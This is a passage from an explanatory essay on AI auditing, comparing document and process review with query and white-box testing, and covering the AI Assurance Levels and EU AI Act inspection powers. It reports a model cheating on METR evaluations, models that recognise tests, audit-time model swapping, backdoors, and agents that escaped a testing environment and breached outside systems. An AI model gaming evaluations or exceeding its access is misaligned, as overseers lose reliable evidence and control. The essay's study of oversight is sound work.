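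The two researchers followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford, which could have biased the study, although the researchers openly discuss the audit's weaknesses.

The auditors first assessed how the company governed AI overall, then looked more closely at selected projects that developed or used it. At both stages they interviewed decision-makers and read a sample of documents. They did not review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail, even for the selected projects.

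The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. One auditor said the richest information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions. Mökander and Floridi likewise thought the most fruitful moments came when auditors and in-house experts argued about how to measure a model's properties.

The published account gives no verdict on any system, but it describes several problems in how the company governed them:

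- Some parts of the company had still not heard of the internal document that turned the principles into more concrete requirements.
- Research staff tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts, so a "high-risk" system could mean different things in different departments.
- Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager said that his or her team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. The company dealt with this by listing examples. A routine statistical test during data analysis was outside the rules, but an automated one that sorted patients into groups for a clinical trial was covered.
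- The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for closer review.
- Neither the company nor the auditors could fully see how outside suppliers had trained their systems. An employee who was asked about one system's training data had tried to get access to it and failed.

The auditors could not have made most of these useful discoveries by running a model. The missing inventory also weakens the rest of the audit, because a department that helps choose which projects the auditors examine can steer them towards its best-documented work. The trouble with suppliers could get worse. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies strict rules only to systems it builds itself, its staff may send risky projects elsewhere.

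Some employees were puzzled by the exercise. One complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Another worried that colleagues were preparing for the audit for its own sake. But the approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and pushed departments to set up procedures for following them. The researchers observed this directly, so it is probably the study's best-supported benefit.

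The audit of AstraZeneca took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three or four people working full-time. About four more staff had spent 2020 and 2021 coordinating the company's work on AI governance. AstraZeneca could easily afford this, but a start-up with ten employees could not. A short questionnaire would cost far less, but it would remove the follow-up questions that the auditor valued most.

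The claim that process review exposes few secrets is better supported. AstraZeneca's auditors needed neither the company's code nor its data. Many companies will agree to process access because it leaves so much concealed, which Koshiyama and colleagues count against it.

Mökander and Floridi write that such an audit can verify claims about a company's quality management, but is "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects that autonomous, self-learning systems may have over time. The limit also applies to fixed models. AstraZeneca's auditors did not examine outputs, so they could not have confirmed how a fixed model behaved beyond what its documents reported. The researchers also did not try to measure whether the audit changed the behaviour of any system.

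### Giving staff standing to object

Defenders of checklists also value what happens within a team before an audit. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews, drafted a fairness checklist, and revised it after two rounds of workshops in which participants marked which items would be easy or difficult to carry out.

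The practitioners said that fairness usually depended on whoever happened to care about it. An engineer might notice a problem and mention it to a colleague at the next desk. One participant said there was "no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so anyone who spoke up became an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others feared that speaking up would hurt their careers, and one was unimpressed by senior staff who told junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry.

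A checklist can help by making it part of the team's job to discuss possible harms. If the team must do this before it chooses its data, someone who raises a concern is following the procedure rather than holding up the work. Participants in the study by Madaio and colleagues had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. One recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems but now "definitely block shipping". Madaio and colleagues compare this to surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen.

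The finished checklist covers a system from first idea to use after launch. It asks teams to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms and to define their own fairness criteria, but it sets no thresholds. Participants had worried that teams would game any fixed number. One remembered people completing software security checklists and wrongly assuming that this had made them safe. Another said that incentives rewarded product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.

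Participants said a checklist is likely to become box-ticking if managers reward only speed, if it does not fit how a team already works, or if it implies that completing it guarantees fairness. They wanted visible support from senior leaders and the freedom to adapt the items to their own products.

Adapting a checklist takes more effort than it sounds. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners how they would fit the same checklist to their own systems. The practitioners had to work out what fairness meant for a particular product and persuade colleagues to agree, which employers seldom recognised as real work. But these discussions could also give a team a shared language for fairness. A company that gives every team a generic form avoids this effort but probably loses much of the benefit.

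Open questions that prompt good debate within a team produce answers that an outside auditor can hardly evaluate. A note that the team "scrutinised the system for harms" could describe an afternoon of difficult discussion or two minutes at the end of a meeting. An auditor learns much more from an impact ratio of 0.75, but a required ratio is the kind of item that the participants expected teams to game. A regulator that wants both honest discussion and usable evidence may have to ask for them separately.

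The 2020 study reports what practitioners expected a checklist to do. Madaio and colleagues left trials with working teams for later, so the study doesn't establish whether teams that use a checklist build fairer systems. They recruited many participants through referrals and calls for volunteers, so people who already cared about fairness may be overrepresented.

### When a good process produces a bad system

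The objection to relying on process review is that a team can follow a good process and still build a bad system. It might name an accountable manager, document its data and hold every discussion on the checklist, then release a tool that treats women unfairly.

Defenders of process review can accept all of this and still argue that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, and that nobody has the resources to test every system thoroughly. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends combining self-assessment with independent evaluation. Self-assessments help companies find risks and build expertise, and they give independent evaluators something to check, while the riskiest systems may need outside evaluation. Koshiyama and colleagues go further for the lowest-risk uses, such as sales forecasting, where they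 consider guidelines to be enough oversight and do not call for an external auditor.

Process review can find more defective systems than model testing in the same number of hours, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 hours to check systems that could each do about the same harm, and one in ten has a serious defect. A process review takes 20 hours and catches 30 per cent of the defective systems it covers, while a test of the model takes 200 hours and catches 80 per cent. The regulator could review 500 systems and expect to catch 15 defective ones, or test 50 and expect to catch 4.

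| | Systems covered | Defective systems among them | Defective systems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reviews only | 500 | 50 | 15 |
| Model tests only | 50 | 5 | 4 |

The weaker method catches almost four times as many defective systems because it covers ten times as many systems. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that process reviews catch 30 per cent of defective systems. If they caught only 8 per cent, the two methods would tie. For a defect that leaves no trace in documents or interviews, the figure could be close to zero, and reviewing more systems would not help. Establishing whether real reviews come anywhere near 30 per cent requires evidence beyond the argument from proportionality.

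The example also assumes that every system could do the same amount of harm. If one of the 500 systems could do a hundred times as much harm as any other, testing it would be well worth giving up ten process reviews. But the regulator must first know which system that is, and it often relies on the developer to identify it. Canada's questionnaire gives fewer risk points to a department that does not know the answer, and the EU's AI Act lets a provider make the first judgement about whether its system is exempt. If a dangerous system's risk is underrated at this stage, the system gets only a process review, which is less likely than testing to reveal the danger.

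Stakes that are low for each employer can also add up. A tool that ranks applications for one small employer affects few people, but if a thousand employers buy it, the same fault reaches all their applicants. One good test of the shared model could find the fault, so completing a thousand separate checklists would waste time.

Some critics doubt that process review is a light burden. In a document that NTIA quotes, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argue that relying mainly on audits, especially audits that companies or their contractors carry out, tends to strengthen the largest firms and overburden small ones. The 2,000 hours at AstraZeneca give this argument some support, although a small firm with a single low-risk system should need far less.

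Proportionality is least helpful for the most capable general-purpose models. They fit the theory of management-based regulation well because their uses are so varied and their effects so hard to measure, but they can also do a great deal of harm, which is a reason to want more than a process review. Coglianese and Lazer's example suggests that management-based regulation can combine process review with direct testing. The Department of Agriculture has the right to review each meat plant's safety plan, though it was years behind in doing so, and it also tests the meat for *Salmonella*.

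## The case that an auditor must be able to query the model

The US government tests meat as well as reading safety plans because even a good plan cannot show whether a particular batch is contaminated. The computer scientists Cen and Alur (2024) make a similar argument about AI in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model. Their main reason is that even a full and truthful account of how a company built a model does not establish how the model behaves.

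### Four things an auditor could examine

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" and the trained model itself.

If few women appear in a screening tool's training data, an auditor may suspect that the tool scores women badly. But the auditor can't confirm this from the data alone, because developers can train many different models on the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Researchers call this model multiplicity. For example, two vendors could train tools on the same past job applications with different settings, and only one of the tools might penalise career breaks.

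The training procedure includes the type of model, the objective that training optimises and the checks the developer used to pick a final version. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. This example supports process review, since an auditor who had seen that weight could have asked the company to justify it. But the auditor could not have learned from the weight how much more misinformation people were seeing.

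The skeleton is the model's architecture and the way the system's components fit together, without the parameters learned in training. When the social media platform X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of what it showed users came from accounts they did not follow. An auditor could compare such a fact with the company's public claims. But two models with identical skeletons can behave very differently after training.

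Access to the trained model avoids the problem of multiplicity, because the auditor examines the one model that people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part. They set black-box access as the minimum because a crash test is enough to produce evidence about that particular car. With black-box access, the company does not have to reveal its code, the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture.

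The argument leaves out an important part of many process reviews, the vendor's test results for the finished tool. Multiplicity is no objection to these results, or to an employer's records of the tool's past decisions, because both concern the model in question. But the company selected this evidence, so an outside reader has to trust its competence and honesty. Cen and Alur therefore make a strong case against inferring behaviour from data, code or design, but a weaker one against reading test results.

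They also overstate what queries can prove when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor is querying the model in use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform could run a lenient model during an audit and switch back afterwards, and that observers have found such discrepancies between audits and real operation.

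Cen has since helped to show how hard this kind of cheating is to catch. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,500 small classifiers for *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) and simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They then trained detectors to spot the substitutions, scoring them on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Detectors that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no output scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Those that saw the raw score and all the internal layers averaged roughly 0.7. These were toy models with five input features each, so the figures may not carry over to commercial systems. But the underlying problem is general, because a plausible output contains no sign of which input produced it. To establish firmly that outputs came from the deployed model, an auditor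 needs some other check, such as sending the same queries through ordinary accounts on the live service.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur also propose a way to decide how much evidence an audit needs. They write a legal requirement as a function g of the model f, and call the model compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. If a rule allows selection rates for men and women to differ by at most η, then g(f) is the size of the difference minus η. The auditor tests a null hypothesis against an alternative:

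- H₀: g(f) ≤ 0, so the model complies.
- H₁: g(f) > 0, so it does not.

The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption. The auditor keeps it unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to reject it.

Suppose an auditor sends a screening tool applications from 200 men and 200 women. It passes 80 of the men, or 40 per cent, and 60 of the women, or 30 per cent, which makes the impact ratio 0.75. The presumption is that the tool passes both groups at the same rate (η = 0). Across both groups, it passed 35 per cent, so:

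z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.1

The two-sided p-value is about 0.04, meaning that if the tool passed men and women at the same rate, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4 per cent of such samples. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false accusation would reject the presumption.

The company file described at the start had the same ratio of 0.75 and the same number of applicants, but its lower selection rates gave a z of only 1.70, so the auditor could not rule out chance. An auditor with black-box access could send the tool 1,000 applications from each group. If the rates stayed at 30 and 22.5 per cent, z would be about 3.8, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. But the extra applications would have to be realistic, and Cen and Alur warn that constructing them differently can lead to very different results.

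The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. Suppose the law instead requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. With 80 men and 60 women passed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.98, so the true ratio could easily be on either side of 0.8. The vendor can't prove compliance and the auditor can't prove non-compliance, so the tool passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it doesn't.

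A presumption of compliance also gives companies a reason to hand over as little data as possible, since a small sample seldom proves a violation. Cen and Alur make this criticism of New York's hiring law, which does not say what period the data must cover. A presumption of non-compliance gives companies a reason to hand over more, because they must prove that their tools comply. If a tool passed 40 of 100 applicants in each group, the pass rates would be equal, but a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level could not show that their ratio was above 0.8. A sample with 80 of 200 passing in each group would be just enough to show it.

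According to Cen and Alur, New York's rules also require a "statistically significant" audit without stating which presumption the audit should test. An auditor can use statistical significance to reject a presumption but not to confirm one. If the presumption is that a tool is fair, and the tool is in fact fair, it makes no sense to ask for more data until the result is significant.

Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access when a law concerns selection rates, provided the auditor knows what realistic applicants look like. Goyal and colleagues found some support for this when they estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 small classifiers. When the auditor's own statistical model was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor negotiating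 with the vendor of a screening tool should probably ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

### Testing for rare failures

Some requirements concern failures that should almost never happen, such as a bank's chatbot revealing one customer's details to another. Suppose an auditor sends the chatbot 3,000 independent queries and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of queries. Lowering the limit to 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 queries without a failure.

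The result applies only to the kind of query the auditor sampled. If all 3,000 were ordinary questions about accounts, the result does not show how often the chatbot would disclose data to someone trying to trick it. Even for ordinary questions, a failure rate just under 0.1 per cent would mean almost 1,000 failures a day on a service that handles a million queries daily.

An auditor who only reads documents has no independent evidence for either of these statements, because the company chooses the inputs and supplies the counts.

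An auditor who runs tests can still make errors. If a compliant system is tested against 20 requirements, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. Cen and Alur acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

### Why queries may not be enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) think Cen and Alur's minimum is too low for a rigorous audit, as their title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, suggests. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule out failures without further assumptions. The rule of three assumes that future inputs will resemble the ones tested, and an attacker will look for inputs that don't. For example, a model with a backdoor might behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, which 3,000 ordinary queries would almost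 certainly not contain.

An auditor with only black-box access also cannot see how the parts of a system work together. A chatbot may seem safe because a separate filter blocks harmful answers that the model still produces. If the filter fails or someone removes it, the audit result no longer applies. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

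Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have white-box access and thorough outside-the-box access as well.

| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Evidence of how the system responds to the auditor's inputs | Why it fails, and failures that the auditor's inputs do not trigger |
| White-box | Faster searches for failures, and tests for hidden abilities | What the developer knew and why it made its choices |
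| Outside-the-box | Clues about where to test, causes of faults, and the developer's response to them | How the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tested |

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. By trying this, an auditor can find out whether the model still has the dangerous ability.

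Examining a model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that something is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can only supply examples in which it does or doesn't. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues conceded that these methods were imperfect and that nobody had found a way to analyse large models thoroughly.

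Later experiments partly support the case for deeper access. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, a detector given 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, while one given 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. But detectors that scored 0.99 with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, and for some of these kinds, more access lowered their scores. Deeper access helped most when the auditor already had good examples of the problem.

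Casper and colleagues treat documentation as a valuable supplement to testing. If a developer's records show that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, an auditor knows which social biases to test for. Reports of internal tests help the auditor avoid repeating work and show how the developer responded when it found a fault. Access to data can reveal problems directly. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child-abuse material, that others had overlooked. A short model card is much less useful to an auditor than full, detailed records of training and testing.

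A process review uses only outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues warn that weak audits, which they say include black-box audits, can give regulators and the public false confidence in a system. That risk must be at least as great when the auditor has never run the model, unless the report makes no claims about the model's behavior.

Companies object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or the models themselves. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer could let auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or invite them to work in a secure room on its premises. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle sensitive information under comparable rules. These answers are reasonable, although Casper and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to design a remote system that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

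Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, so the two papers disagree mainly about how often an auditor needs more. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary and doubt that auditors could tailor their methods to every system. Their view seems right for a screening tool and a rule about selection rates, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model that might have a dangerous ability its developer has trained it not to show but has not removed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which requires query access at all its AI Assurance Levels, says that high-stakes questions may also require access to the model's internals. It reports that outsiders' access to internals is still very limited and depends on the developer's discretion.

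### When testing gives no clear answer

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR much more than basic query access, supplying two versions of the model, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a guide to setting up the tests.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

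| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The effect of counting cheating as success had grown quickly. In METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.4, it raised the estimate from about 6 hours to about 13, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the higher estimate was more than twenty times the lower one.

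METR still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly ahead of others on software and research tasks. So an auditor with extensive model access had to rely partly on the developer's own results, which are a process reviewer's starting point. But METR knew how fragile the headline number was because it had run the tests. A reviewer who received only a report of "11 hours" could not have known this.

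A score also depends on the tools and computing budget that the tester gives the model. OpenAI's playbook cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models' hacking ability, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so a low score in such a test may mean only that the tester stopped too early.

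Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced language models often can. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results do not show how it will behave in ordinary use. Recognition alone does not prove that the model's behaviour changed. When the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to underperform, the model's written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 52 per cent of samples, but it still answered correctly. An auditor may find the correct answers reassuring and still wonder what the model would have done had it shown no such signs.

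### What a developer's answers can add

METR asks developers questions as well as testing their models. In 2025 it introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. OpenAI updated its answers to a later questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarises the kind of assurances involved.

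OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Test scores alone may not settle this, because a model that conceals an ability and a model that lacks it can give the same answers. OpenAI also said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results and had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, but querying a model cannot establish what its developer's staff know.

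Other answers were about the company. OpenAI said it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR needed to know this because a model with a modest ability to cause harm is more dangerous if it has an easy opportunity to do so.

METR wrote that it had "not independently verified" these statements and assumed they were true. Its conclusions therefore depend on them, and a false answer about training might not show up in the test scores. Still, the questions were precise enough that an internal message or a former employee could later prove an answer wrong, so a company takes a greater risk by signing such a statement than by saying that it tests its models responsibly.

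METR went further in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission. Tests can show much about means, but opportunity depends on how each company uses and monitors its agents, so METR also needed information from the companies. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

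An auditor that can query a model can still depend on the company that grants the access. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says both sides informally understood the review to be about confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The four companies that took part in the risk report had no right to approve its public version, but any of them could have withdrawn silently beforehand. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement.

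### Behaviour and conduct

The case for query access is strongest when an auditor wants to vouch for a model's behaviour without relying on the company's account. Many audits also have to judge the company's conduct, such as whether it looked for problems, what it found and what it did next. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent.

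The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) similarly warns that a technical audit alone is not a sufficient regulatory inspection. It describes six technical methods, from reading code to using programs that impersonate users, but says a regulator also needs the platform's policies and interviews with the staff who carry them out. For example, a test might show that harmful videos reach children, but the regulator would need the policies and interviews to learn whether the company's rules allowed the videos or its moderators failed to apply the rules.

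Investigations of past incidents need both kinds of evidence too. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Queries could have helped to show whether the model would do it again, though the investigators would still have needed logs and witnesses to establish what the agents did during the breach.

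The same is true of more ordinary systems. Two vendors might sell screening tools that each pass 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. One vendor has never compared the groups. The other found the gap a year ago, and its managers decided that fixing it would delay the launch. An auditor who could only query the tools would give both vendors the same report.

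## The case for documents first and more access as risk rises

An auditor could tell those two vendors apart by reading their files, and could confirm the selection rates by querying their tools. Doing both for every system would be expensive. Under a graded approach, every review starts with documents, and the auditor gets deeper access only when there is a reason.

A regulator may ask for more access because a tool's use is risky or because its documents raise doubts. It might test every tool used in hiring, whatever the vendor has written, or only those with something wrong in the file, such as an impact ratio with no sample size. The choice matters when a vendor hides a fault behind tidy documents, because a regulator that tests only when in doubt may see no reason to test the tool, while one that tests all hiring tools would still test it.

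### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a detailed version of this approach with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and takes less on trust.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), the auditor examines one system and can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought, and switch off the filters that block harmful questions and answers. Most of what the auditor learns about the company comes from an organisation chart, a few interviews and written statements about training, which the auditor mostly accepts without checking. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes skilled prompting to bring out, a safety policy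 that staff ignore, or a model that the company never mentioned.

AAL-2, moderate assurance, also covers the company's wider practices. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The company's documents guide the work, but the conclusion rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. For example, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. The auditor also uses statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one customers get, which makes it harder for the company to submit one model for the audit and sell another. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving the audit team.

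At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor has white-box access to every model and can examine any area of concern. The auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. Records of the company's chip use should reveal any large undisclosed training run. The auditor should catch most concealment, but would still depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended. Brundage and colleagues accept that a reader who expected the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

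AAL-4, the very high assurance level, is for that reader. Several independent teams inspect sites without warning, and checks built into the hardware are meant to expose even well-funded deception. It could be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion might still succeed.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
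|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The access widens from one system to the whole company because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the danger the company poses. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model with broader permissions is not. The company might relax a filter a week after the audit. It might protect its public service carefully but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without the safeguards. A process reviewer can make the same mistakes,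 and may be more likely to, because the company often chooses which systems the file describes.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. A regulator could apply this risk-based trigger using public test results, without relying on the company's file, but would miss a company whose best model was secret.

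### Why AAL-1 counts for more than self-assessment

Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 review would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they still treat it as the starting point because it provides "meaningful evidence compared to self-assessment alone". They don't argue for this at length, but their description of the level supplies a reason. The auditor brings private tests, so the company can't prepare the model for the questions or leave out the ones it failed. Brundage and colleagues also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries.

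These are good reasons to believe an AAL-1 report, but they do not show that it is more thorough than a self-assessment. The company's own staff have full access and know the model well, so they may find faults that an outside auditor would miss in three weeks. However, a customer can't easily tell a careful self-assessment from a careless one.

The advantage also depends heavily on being able to query the model, so the argument for AAL-1 is much weaker when applied to a third-party audit based on documents alone.

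### Documents first in European law

The EU's AI Act has one order of access for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as the screening tool, *Article 74*, in the European Commission's official text, gives national authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data it used for training, validation and testing. They can demand the source code only if both of these conditions hold:

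- They need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- They have exhausted the tests and checks they can do with the provider's data and documentation, or those checks have proved insufficient.

An authority that doubted the vendor's impact ratio would therefore have to start with the test data, and could ask for the code only if the data didn't resolve the doubt.

Source code is a strange choice for the highest level of access. Cen and Alur's argument about model multiplicity implies that an authority could read every line of a training program and still not know how the finished tool treats women. Article 74 mentions APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, as a way to reach documents and data, but it isn't clear that this includes querying the model.

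However, Article 74 also applies the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which allows unannounced inspections and lets officials obtain samples under a cover identity. In principle, an official could buy access to the screening tool as an ordinary customer and test it without warning, even if nothing in the vendor's file looked suspicious. Authorities have not yet enforced the high-risk requirements because these do not start to apply until December 2027.

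For general-purpose models, the European Commission starts by asking providers for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* then allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if those answers are not enough to judge compliance. The Office may also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, even if the provider's documents and answers are adequate. It may do this particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

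*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything that the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that it is harder for the provider to learn the test questions. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

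This is close to the white-box access of AAL-3. But AAL-3 lasts for years, while the Commission would carry out a particular evaluation for a stated purpose.

### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than thirty recipients. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

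The Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. They concerned the Hugging Face breach and another summer incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

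All of these steps are requests for information. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases, but there is no public sign that it has yet used Article 92 to evaluate one. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, so the Commission may also face a legal dispute.

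In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff and tools to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is sensible, because a legal right to a model's weights is of little use to an authority without the staff to examine them.

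### Where American rules stop

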